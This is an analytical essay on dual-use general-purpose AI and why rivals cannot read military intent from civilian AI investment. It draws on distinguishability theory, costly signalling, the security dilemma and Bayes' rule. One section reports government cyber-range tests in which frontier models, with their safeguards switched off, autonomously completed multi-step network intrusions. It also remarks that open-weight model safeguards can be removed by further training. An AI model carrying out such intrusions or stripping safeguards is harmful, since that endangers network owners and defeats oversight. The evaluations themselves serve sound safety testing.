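# Dual-use general-purpose AI and the difficulty of reading military intent from civilian capabilities

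## Background: signals, intentions and general-purpose AI

When a state builds a very large data centre for artificial intelligence (AI) and says that it is for commerce, a rival government wants to know whether the state means to use it, now or later, to strengthen its armed forces. The rival can photograph the site from orbit, estimate how much electricity it draws and guess at the number of chips inside. But processors that run a search engine or help to design a drug could also run military planning software, and the building would look the same from above. The statement about commerce may well be true, but a state with military plans would also make it.

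Scholars of international relations studied problems of this kind in navies, railways and missiles long before AI. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work, and the rest comes from export control and the economics of technology.

### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. The term took hold in export control. From January 1950, the United States and its allies ran an informal body called CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Communist bloc. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, describes how it worked. CoCom's lists of munitions and nuclear materials caused little argument because the purpose of these goods was clear. Most of the work came from a third list of industrial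 goods, which included "dual-use items" such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members could sell some of these freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used them, evidently because the item alone did not show whether its use would be military.

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit the same office with coining the term in the 1990s, but that date is at least ten years too late. By then the term also had a second meaning. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, the Pentagon began funding research with both commercial and military applications in the early 1980s, so "dual-use" covered goods to buy from one's own industry as well as goods to keep from a rival. The lawyer Clark McFadden, opening a session in the National Academies' *Dual-Use Technologies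 and National Security*, called the term "curious and often elusive" because nearly every technology has more than one application. He had a point, since even a lorry is dual-use. The label is informative only with some idea of how many uses a thing has and how easily its owner can switch between them.

General-purpose technologies, as economists call them, are at the far end of that scale. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) take three characteristics of these technologies from the economic literature. They keep improving for a long time. They become pervasive, with many different uses across many industries (screws fail this test because every trade uses them, but always to fasten things together). Their benefits also depend on changes in the technologies around them. For example, factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy; the large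 gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, and armed forces found almost as many uses for it as factories did. Ding and Dafoe list wireless telegraphy to coordinate fleets, searchlights against night attacks, diesel-electric propulsion for submarines and electric systems for aiming guns. They argue that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but not every dual-use technology is general-purpose. Aircraft engines, for example, serve airlines and air forces but have few other uses. An observer counting a rival's power stations in 1930 had to consider a much wider range of uses, including trams, street lamps, aluminium works and shipyards. The power stations did bear on military strength because, as Ding and Dafoe argue, armed forces exploit a general-purpose technology best when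 they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. But the observer could not infer from them what the rival intended to do with that strength. Ding and Dafoe think AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity.

### Training, fine-tuning and compute

General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks and take on new ones without being rebuilt from scratch. Researchers also call them foundation models. Such a model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights using a vast body of data, such as text from the internet, until the outputs are good. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that uses a smaller, chosen body of data to adapt an existing model to a particular kind of work.

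Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models are easier to adapt from one field to another than older machine learning. A developer could take a model that helps doctors with diagnosis and adapt it to sort casualties on a battlefield. The developer also may not know all of a model's uses when training ends. Hickey notes that GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in 2023, could navigate a map although nobody had trained it to do so. Even an honest declaration of what a model is for would therefore be incomplete.

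Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. The need for it explains the size of the building in the puzzle. According to figures Hickey cites, the compute used to train the most advanced models doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022, a roughly three-hundredfold increase in seven years. A company with purely commercial ambitions therefore had good reason to build on a scale that would once have looked strange.

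A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, in which case it has some idea of who the users are and can cut them off. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the open-weight model, run it on private machines and fine-tune it without the developer's knowledge. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that the US and Chinese militaries both use Llama, the open-weight family from the US company Meta, which would mean that rival armed forces have built on the same civilian product.

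### Capability and intention

Capability is what a state could do with what it has, and intention is what it means to do. The difference is most visible in a crisis. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union had placed nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba. They saw President Kennedy's central question as how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, and a more accurate count of the missiles would not have answered it.

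Intentions are harder to assess than chips or megawatts because they cannot be counted and can change while the hardware stays in place. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who sincerely accept the present order cannot bind their successors to it, and that new opportunities arise. General-purpose technology makes intentions even harder to read because a government may not yet have decided whether to use it militarily. It can approve a data centre for commerce in good faith and leave the military question to whoever governs in ten years.

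### Cheap talk and costly signals

Where a decision does exist, it is private information, known to the state but not to its rival. The state can announce its decision, but the rival can't rely on the announcement, just as a buyer can't rely on a used-car seller's claim that the car runs perfectly. The seller knows the car's condition and the buyer doesn't, and the claim is so easy to make that the owner of a bad car will make it too. Theorists call such statements cheap talk.

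Now suppose the seller can offer to pay for all repairs for a year, and this promise adds £600 to what a buyer will pay. The owner of a sound car expects £100 of repairs, so he gains £500 by making the offer. The owner of a wreck expects £1,500 of repairs and would lose £900, so he doesn't make it. The buyer therefore learns something about the car from whether the seller makes the offer. This works because the £600 gain lies between the two sellers' repair costs. Both sellers would offer a guarantee that lasted only a week, and neither would make a gesture that cost £1,000 whatever the state of the car.

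A signal is any statement or action from which another state draws conclusions about the sender's strength or aims, and a costly signal is one whose drawbacks would deter a sender with different aims from imitating it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, specifies that a credible signal must be costly for a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly for an honest one. If it is costly for both, honest states will also hold back and send only weak signals that dishonest states can copy. *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI policy, where leaders can make pledges that would damage them politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down. Costly signals fall into different kinds depending on whether the sender bears the cost immediately or only if it breaks its word.

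The data centre may cost billions, but a state with military aims would spend the same amount and earn it back from the same customers. Spending alone therefore doesn't distinguish peaceful from military aims, so it is not a costly signal of peaceful intent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that before construction starts the rival puts the chance that the state has military aims for its AI at 30 per cent. If a state would build the centre with a probability of 90 per cent whether or not it had such aims, seeing the finished building leaves the estimate at 30 per cent. If the facility instead has no plausible customers, and a purely commercial state would build it only 5 per cent of the time while a state with military aims would still build it 90 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to about 89 per cent. Jervis made the same observation about transport, where new facilities alarm other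 states more if they have no commercial value, because only military reasons can then explain them. AI data centres nearly always have commercial value, so the rival learns a good deal about capability from seeing one built but hardly changes its estimate of intention.

### The security dilemma

A rival in this position may build more of its own as a precaution, which can make both sides less safe even if neither wants a conflict. Jervis's 1978 article is the classic account of this problem, known as the security dilemma, in which a state takes steps to protect itself and others feel less safe and respond in kind. A householder can bar the windows without making the neighbours less safe, but many of the things states do for their own safety reduce the safety of others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off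 trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended, and Germans before the First World War were well aware of this.

Jervis gives an example involving a civilian technology, the railway. A 1903 British army memorandum discussed whether to build a line towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain a considerable *defensive* advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain a considerable *offensive* one if it alone built. If both built, both would have spent a good deal of money, and Britain would be no better or worse off than before. He therefore favoured building. He did not list the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

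Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive equipment from defensive equipment. When they can, the dilemma nearly disappears, because peaceful states can recognise one another and an aggressor's purchases give others time to react. Diplomats between the wars doubted that anyone could make this distinction. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon's character depends on "which end of it you are looking at", and the French foreign minister concluded that one had to enquire into the intentions of the country concerned. That is circular, since everybody hoped to infer those intentions from the weapons. Sir John Simon, for Britain, gave what seems to me the better answer, that a blurred border still leaves plenty of territory clearly on one side or the other. For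 a dual-use technology, the corresponding question is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which scholars call its distinguishability.

A state caught in a security dilemma wants to convince others that it is harmless, and signalling for this purpose is called reassurance. In a dispute over territory or trade, the state instead wants to look so strong or determined that the other side gives way, which is coercive bargaining. Yoder defines reassurance by the temptation to downplay a conflict of aims, and bargaining by the temptation to exaggerate it. Two countries can be engaged in both at once. In Yoder's example, the United States and China bargain over Taiwan while Washington remains unsure whether China means to uphold or challenge the wider economic order. A government in that position may have reason to present its AI industry as peaceful one day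 and formidable the next.

### Who sends the signals and who reads them

The word "states" covers several actors with different roles. Governments issue declarations and set budgets, while armed forces buy and test systems. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes strong interest from both great powers: the United States sees value in the most advanced models for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning, and the Chinese army has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence infrastructure. Intelligence agencies mainly try to find out what the other side has not chosen to announce, though they also use AI themselves.

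Private companies complicate the reading of signals more than the older theory allows for. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, a handful of firms dominate the industry from chip design to the training of the leading models, and governments increasingly depend on them to modernise their armed forces. A firm that announces a giant data centre is usually addressing investors and customers, and may exaggerate for their benefit, while analysts abroad treat the announcement as news about a country. The same report recounts that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later lifted the restriction. A foreign ministry could read that as a change in US policy or as a business decision, and would have trouble proving either. CSET accordingly counts companies as senders in their own right, and one of its three case studies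 examines how they signal when they develop and release language models.

The data-centre puzzle therefore leaves two questions open. The first is why rivals can learn so little about a state's military aims from its civilian AI industry, even though much of that industry is in plain view. The second is how much room this gives the state for misrepresentation, meaning a deliberately false picture of its strength, its aims or the uses of its systems, when everything a rival can photograph is consistent with that picture.

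## Why military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart

A rival can infer a state's purpose from its equipment only if military equipment differs visibly from civilian equipment. Jervis was concerned with the difference between attack and defence, but Hickey points out that with AI, an observer must know whether a data centre serves an army before it makes much sense to ask whether it is offensive or defensive.

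*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, gives the most careful account of distinguishability, which is how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones. It traces the idea to a study that Volpe published in 2019 about 3D printing in nuclear programmes. A traditional workshop contains moulds and special tools from which a visitor can guess what it makes. A 3D printer builds objects in layers from a digital file, so the same machine could make a reactor part one day and a weapon part the next. But a manufacturer could also fit printers with sensors that give inspectors a better record of peaceful work than an old workshop did, so Volpe didn't conclude that printers must favour deception. AI is similar because much of the difference between a civilian and a military product lies in files.

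### Four attributes of distinguishability

Vaynman and Volpe look at four attributes of a technology. The most obvious is its physical characteristics. Size, shape and building materials distinguish a warship from a merchant vessel, whereas some dual-use biological agents are microscopic. Development pathways are the equipment and methods used to make the civilian and military products. If the two pathways overlap, a state can make much of the progress towards a weapon while claiming another purpose. Deployment patterns are where and how the owner uses the technology. In the 1970s, for example, American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles sat in silos at isolated ranges. The last attribute is how quickly the technology can be converted from civilian to military use, which matters because a slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

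The attributes can point in different directions, and Vaynman and Volpe then judge which of them matters most for the technology in question.

Nuclear technology does badly on all four. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An energy programme and a weapons programme follow much the same path until engineers start on the weapon itself. In a 1963 estimate, US intelligence called the early part of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". A state can also convert its programme faster as it accumulates material.

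How easily analysts can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones can change over time. In 1962, US analysts had found the main Soviet space facilities but could not distinguish the space programme from the missile force, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 they could do so easily. Space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, while the missiles had moved into hardened silos. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to changes in the rockets and their deployment, not to better US satellites.

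Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Drones also became harder to distinguish from about 2006. Because this difficulty can change over time, military and civilian AI may not always be as hard to tell apart as they are today.

### The layers of an AI system

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to be indistinguishable from civilian AI unless inspectors could see the source code. Even the source code of a modern model would be of limited help, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and researchers can only partly explain how these billions of numbers produce a given output. But a finished weapon contains much more than a model, so it makes sense to apply the four attributes to each layer separately. This goes beyond how Vaynman and Volpe used them, since their historical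 data leaves out components such as microprocessors. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Layer | Physical characteristics | Development pathway | Deployment pattern | Speed of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Same in most data centres; tougher types in some weapons | Largely shared | Similar in data centres, distinct inside a weapon | Fast: the owner only changes the task |
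| Data centres | Nearly identical from above | Shared builders and equipment | Distinct if on a military base | Fast, apart from added security |
| Training data | Files look alike; contents can differ greatly | Shared for web text, separate for intelligence records | Secret data stays on closed networks | Slow to collect, quick to copy |
| General-purpose model weights | Identical | Shared | A copy can run on any suitable machine | Very fast |
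| Fine-tuned models | Same kind of file | Separates with the choice of data | Distinct if on a classified network | Days or weeks once the data exists |
| Targeting tool | Ordinary screens and servers | Separates in data, testing and links to weapons | Command posts and classified networks | Slower: connections and trials take time |
| Drone | Small types look alike; large armed types differ | Partly shared airframes and electronics, separate munitions | Military units, ranges and exercises | Fast for small types, slow for large ones |

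An outsider can learn very little about military intent from chips, data centres and general-purpose weights. Hickey notes that a state can plausibly say it is buying advanced chips for smartphones, gaming or finance. He does see one difference, in that armed forces in the field often care more about durability, security and reliability than about speed. The chip inside a missile may therefore be an older and tougher design than the one in a data centre. However, a planning tool can run on ordinary servers in an air-conditioned room, and Hickey accepts that military research and intelligence processing could use off-the-shelf chips.

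Military and civilian AI differ more clearly in their data. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI systems have no special hardware or software, and that the data they learn from makes them unique. A collection of sonar recordings or reports on enemy units has few civilian uses. Hickey points out that an inspector would learn more from the small data set that a developer chose for fine-tuning than from the vast general one used to train the original model. But some data has both civilian and military uses. Companies gather personal data to sell advertising and answer searches, and Khlaaf and colleagues warn that the same data can help an army identify and follow people.

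Armed forces keep their secret data on classified networks, which they separate from the internet. A model on such a network is almost certainly used for government work, but not necessarily military work, since foreign ministries have classified networks too. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a model is on a classified network, because nobody moves models there publicly.

Military intent is easier to see in a model's links to weapons than in the model itself. A model that summarises reports becomes part of a targeting system when engineers connect it to sensors and to the people or machines that fire. Hickey rates hardware as the most distinguishable part of an AI system. His example is Aegis, a US missile defence system that uses older, narrower machine learning. It can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly at most other tasks. According to Hickey, this limit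 allowed the United States to show Russia in 2009 that a deployment in the Black Sea was meant to defend against Iran, and Vladimir Putin supported it because it would do little against Russian missiles. More general software that could track missiles of any range would weaken this sort of reassurance but not remove it, since the interceptors would still have to reach their targets.

Developers often test civilian applications openly, whereas armed forces usually test in secret. Military testers also need to check things that few companies care about, such as whether a tool still works when an enemy jams the radio or plants false reports. Tests of planning software are harder to observe than weapon trials because they need only a room with computers, while a weapon trial needs a range that satellites can photograph.

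### One model, from commercial release to military planning

Hickey notes that developers could adapt a model for commercial logistics to military supply. In an invented example, a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to offices, hospitals and hauliers, and an army wants to use it to plan deliveries of fuel and ammunition. The figures that follow are also invented.

The company trains the model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the site needs about 28 megawatts. Satellites and sensors could pick up the power consumption, water use and heat that Hickey lists as signs of training, so an outsider has a good chance of noticing it, but there is no military project to discover at this point.

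Once a company releases a model, foreign governments can test it. British and American testers did this with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such tests measure what a model can do but don't show who else is using it.

Next the army obtains a copy. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, the army has to sign a contract, which a journalist or a published tender may reveal. If the weights are open, an officer can download them. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Hickey warns that such small files are easy to transfer without detection.

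Army engineers fine-tune the copy on records of past exercises, each vehicle's fuel consumption and the loads bridges can bear. They use 64 chips for three days, or 192 chip-days, which is about one part in 9,400 of the 1.8 million chip-days the company used for training. The electrical load is about 90 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. A foreign analyst might find a job advertisement for machine-learning engineers with security clearance, but would have little hope of detecting the fine-tuning itself.

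The engineers then install the model on a classified network and connect it to the databases that record where each unit is and what it has in stock. The model is now clearly a military planning tool, but an outsider would need a spy, a leak or access to the network to find that out.

Finally, staff officers try the tool in an exercise. Satellites can photograph the lorries moving, but the pictures look the same whether a person or a model drew up their timetable. The defence ministry may announce the trial, but the rival must then rely on the ministry's own account of what the tool does.

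Outsiders can see less as the military purpose becomes more definite, because most of what they can observe happens before the army is involved. The exception is the contract the army needs with the company if it has not released the model's weights.

### Military capability as a by-product

In the supply example, somebody decided on a military use, but a developer can also acquire militarily useful capability without anybody making that decision. The best recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and measures whether a model can carry out an entire attack on one without human help.

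The range AISI used in April 2026, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network with weak defences. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was the first model to finish it. According to the news site The Decoder, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also finished another range that no earlier model had completed.

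AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a later and much harder test, in which the network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Month in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
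| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

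OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026) explains that the label means a model can independently develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets. It adds that the researchers thought their findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models had reached that level.

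These results are limited evidence of how the models would perform in real attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, a model that can do this much unaided would interest any armed force.

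The models are general-purpose language models, sold mainly for civilian work. To get through Zero Energy, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and repaired their own tools, and an engineer looking for a fault in a hospital's computer system would want a model to do the same. Much of this skill probably comes from general progress in programming and in long, unsupervised tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that Anthropic had therefore overhyped its own model. If so, the skill is more likely to be a by-product of general progress, because two competing companies reached a similar level at about the same time.

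The tests cannot show that either company reached its scores by accident. But a developer may deliberately train a model in computer security for a commercial purpose, such as selling it to banks that want to find their own weaknesses. A foreign government that saw the scores would therefore learn much about American capability but very little about American military plans.

Safeguards can make outside testing understate even the capabilities of a closed model. A foreign tester who pays for the public version sees what the model does with its safeguards on, while the developer can run it without them. The gap is smaller for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by further training.

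### Hickey's 2024 account and later events

Hickey's July 2024 paper, written while he was at OpenAI, is an early attempt to apply the idea of distinguishability to foundation models. He rated distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, medium for software and high for hardware. He expected military and civilian AI to become harder to tell apart overall as models became more general and more expert in particular fields.

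He also thought uncertainty about capability would make intentions harder to judge. An analyst can know a missile's range, but nobody can reliably predict which specialised skills the next model will have. The Zero Energy result supports this view. AISI's staff had built the test, yet its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A foreign intelligence agency without access to the models would presumably have made a less accurate prediction.

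Hickey proposed measuring how much civilian progress spills over into military strength by dividing the resulting percentage gain in military capability by the percentage gain in civilian capability. If civilian models improve by 20 per cent and military systems gain 2 per cent as a result, the ratio is 0.1, and a rival can watch the civilian industry grow without much alarm. If the ratio is near 1, every commercial release also strengthens the army. Nobody has a unit for military capability, so the ratio is more useful as a way of thinking than as something to calculate. It also measures spillover more than distinguishability, since a rival might know exactly which systems were civilian and still worry about how much they helped the army.

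In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because military use of foundation models was "very limited" and the models were not reliable enough for many military settings. That description is now out of date, given the reports of American and Chinese military use of Llama. He was also somewhat reassured that every company producing the most advanced models was American. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the leading reasoning models in early 2025 with far more efficient training. Hickey's remark that current models had very little ability to inflict harm is the most outdated of his claims, at least for cyber operations. His ranking of the components, with algorithms hardest to distinguish and hardware easiest, still looks sound.

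### Are civilian and military AI the same technology?

Dasdan, a technology consultant, makes a much stronger claim in what he labels a preliminary working paper, calling civilian and military AI "completely inseparable". In his view, the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both purposes, and only the deployment differs. He contrasts this with nuclear technology, where power stations run on low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant looks the same from outside in either case, but an inspector inside can measure how enriched the uranium is, whereas no comparable measurement exists for an AI model.

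Dasdan is largely right about chips, data centres and general-purpose weights. Khlaaf and colleagues agree that the hardware and software are not special, but they don't accept that the resulting systems are the same. They argue that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from, which is why AI companies work with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data. They add that narrow models built for one military purpose can do that job better. Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used to select targets in Gaza, were not foundation models.

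Khlaaf and colleagues' other argument concerns traceability, which means documenting everything that goes into a system during its development and manufacture. Armed forces require this for safety and security. Developers who train a model on text from across the internet, with the help of many unidentified workers, cannot supply such a record, and an enemy may have planted something harmful in the data. The researchers quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". They conclude that governments may have to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models.

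This is a good reason for armed forces to build their own models, but weaker evidence that they do. An army that fears falling behind may accept a commercial model with an incomplete record, and the reports about Llama suggest that some have. Hickey gives a stronger reason to expect military and civilian models to differ in the case of drones. A drone has to navigate in real time with the computing power it can carry, so its makers use different models from those behind an office assistant. He doubts that the same will be true of military planning or weapons research, where weight and delay matter much less.

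The disagreement is partly about how well general-purpose models handle unfamiliar tasks. The Zero Energy result counts against a strict reading of Khlaaf and colleagues' view, since the models found routes that nobody had planted for them. However, the internet has plenty of material about computer security and very little about the sound of a particular submarine or the state of a brigade's vehicles. General models may do well in areas with plenty of public data and still need secret data elsewhere.

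Hickey points out that an armed force adopting a civilian model first has to test it, train its staff in new ways of working and make the model compatible with existing systems. That can take far longer than fine-tuning, so Dasdan goes too far in writing that every civilian advance "immediately enhances" military capability.

Dasdan's claim is therefore wrong about the technology but much closer to the truth about what a foreign observer can see. Once an army has trained an office assistant on its own supply records and connected it to its own databases, the resulting supply planner is a different product. Yet armed forces keep those records, networks and test results secret, so outsiders cannot see most of the differences. If narrow models trained on secret data prove better in the field, military AI may diverge from civilian AI, as missiles once did from space rockets. That split would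 be harder to observe, because the satellites that could photograph missile silos cannot photograph a fine-tuning data set.

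## What an observer can infer from civilian AI investment

An analyst with no access to a rival's fine-tuning data, classified networks or test results still has pictures of its data centres, records of its chip purchases and estimates of its electricity use. If she assigns numbers to a few things she can only guess, she can use probability theory to calculate exactly how far this evidence should change her government's opinion of the rival.

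### Bayes' rule and the data centre

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence. Take the chance that a state has military aims and builds a data centre, and divide it by the chance that a state builds one for any reason at all. The result is the chance that a state which has built one has military aims. In symbols, M stands for military aims, C for purely commercial aims and D for building the data centre:

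P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(D | M) × P(M) + P(D | C) × P(C)]

P(M) is the prior, the analyst's estimate that the state has military aims before she sees the centre. P(D | M) is the probability that a state with military aims would build the centre, and P(D | C) is the probability that a state with commercial aims would build it.

Suppose the analyst's prior that the state is militarily minded is 30 per cent, and that 95 per cent of militarily minded states and 90 per cent of commercial ones would build the centre. (These figures, like the others that follow, are illustrative.) The top of the fraction is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. The bottom is that figure plus 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.63, for the commercial states, a total of 0.915. The analyst's estimate therefore rises from 30 per cent to about 31 per cent.

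Now suppose she has the same 30 per cent suspicion that a rival is using its space programme to hide a missile force, and she finds a missile silo. Perhaps 90 per cent of states that want missiles would build one, compared with 2 per cent of states that only launch satellites. The same calculation gives 0.27 ÷ 0.284, so her estimate rises to about 95 per cent.

The difference comes from the ratio between the two chances, which is 45 for the silo and about 1.06 for the data centre. The building's size and cost matter only if they change that ratio.

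Counting more buildings does not help much either. If the analyst found ten data centres, the same commercial demand would explain them all, so the other nine would add very little to the first. If she mistakenly treated each as a separate piece of evidence, she would multiply by 1.06 ten times and reach about 42 per cent. She could easily become alarmed by many photographs that are nearly worthless as evidence of intent.

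The method's weak point is its inputs. Only a few countries build AI on this scale, so nobody can count cases to find out what share of commercial states would do so. The conclusion holds despite a fair amount of error in that share. Even if only 80 per cent of commercial states would build, the estimate rises only to 34 per cent. The prior matters far more. An analyst who starts at 10 per cent ends just under 11, and one who starts at 60 ends at about 61, so two analysts who disagreed about the rival before the data centre was built will disagree about as much afterwards.

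### Why restraint fails as a signal

In the same example, the analyst would learn more if the rival did *not* build. Militarily minded states choose not to build 5 per cent of the time and commercial ones 10 per cent, so her estimate would fall from 30 per cent to about 18. A peaceful state might therefore try to show its intentions by going without large data centres, but it would also lose all their civilian benefits.

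Let b be the civilian benefit that a state forgoes through restraint, m the extra military benefit that an ambitious state would also forgo, and R the value of being trusted, for instance because rivals arm less or keep selling it chips. A peaceful state holds back if R is at least b. An ambitious state loses b + m by holding back, so it invests if R is less than that. Restraint tells the two apart only if both conditions hold:

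b ≤ R < b + m

Suppose m is 5 and R is 4. If b is 2, the peaceful state gains 2 by holding back, while the ambitious state would lose 3 and therefore invests, so the observer can tell them apart. If b is 20, the peaceful state would lose 16 by holding back and the ambitious state would lose 21, so both invest and the observer can't tell them apart.

The civilian benefit, b, is close to zero for a missile silo, since a state that doesn't want missiles has almost no use for one. For a general-purpose technology, b is very large because the technology has so many civilian uses. A larger military benefit, m, doesn't help an observer infer intent, because a peaceful state doesn't consider m when deciding whether to invest.

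Other states could try to raise R by offering more in return for restraint, but they would have to hit a narrow target.

| b | m | R | Peaceful state | Ambitious state | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Holds back | Invests | Which state is which |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | Invests | Invests | Nothing |
| 20 | 5 | 22 | Holds back | Invests | Which state is which |
| 20 | 5 | 30 | Holds back | Holds back | Nothing |

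With b at 20, the reward has to fall between 20 and 25. Even the state that owns a national AI industry can't estimate the industry's civilian value that precisely.

The model also assumes that trust is worth the same to both kinds of state, which favours restraint as a signal. Yoder points out that a rising state with hostile aims has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because opposition now could keep it from becoming powerful. In his example, the United States struggled to read China's cooperative behaviour in the early 2000s because a hostile China would also have cooperated, to avoid containment and keep growing. If trust is worth 4 to the peaceful state but 8 to the ambitious one, restraint fails to distinguish them even when b is only 2, because the ambitious state would give up 7 to gain 8.

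The probabilities in Bayes' rule therefore depend partly on how each state expects others to judge it, so game theorists work out actions and beliefs together. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2017), do this for a defender who doesn't know whether its opponent is resolute. In the solution, called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side does what is best for it given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the actions by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. When b is 20 and R is 4, both kinds of state invest and the observer's estimate stays at 30 per cent. If a state unexpectedly doesn't invest, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because it would require dividing zero by zero. The observer might conclude that the state is unusually peaceful, or that it couldn't afford the chips.

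A state could try to signal peaceful intent by giving up something with little civilian value, such as fine-tuning models on targeting data. The state would lose little, so this ought to work if outsiders could see whether it had kept its word, but they can't. They can see whether a state limits its data centres, but hardly any state could accept losing the civilian benefits.

### From military use to hostile aims

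The discussion so far has treated "military aims" as a single possibility, but nearly every state with an army will want to use AI militarily, if only to defend itself. An analyst who proved that a rival's army used a language model would still need to find out what the army used it for.

Jervis's 1978 article describes four possible worlds, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive and defensive arms can be told apart. The most dangerous is where attack has the advantage and the arms look alike, because peaceful states then have to buy what an aggressor would buy and have reason to strike first in a crisis. If the arms look alike but defence has the advantage, the security dilemma is milder, since a state can protect itself without threatening others so much. The danger is also smaller if attack has the advantage but outsiders can tell the arms apart.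 The safest world is where defence has the advantage and the arms can be told apart.

With much military AI, offence and defence are hard to tell apart. A tool that schedules fuel deliveries can support an invasion or a retreat, and a model that finds flaws in computer networks is as useful for repairing one's own network as for breaking into another's. It is much less clear whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage, and the answer may differ between cyber operations and land warfare.

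Intent is also hard to infer from weapons. According to Yoder, the offensive and defensive versions of any era's leading weapons are often indistinguishable. Even when defensive weapons are recognisable and cheaper, he adds, a state reveals little by buying only those, because many hostile states would do the same to save money, and only the most aggressive would pay more for offensive ones.

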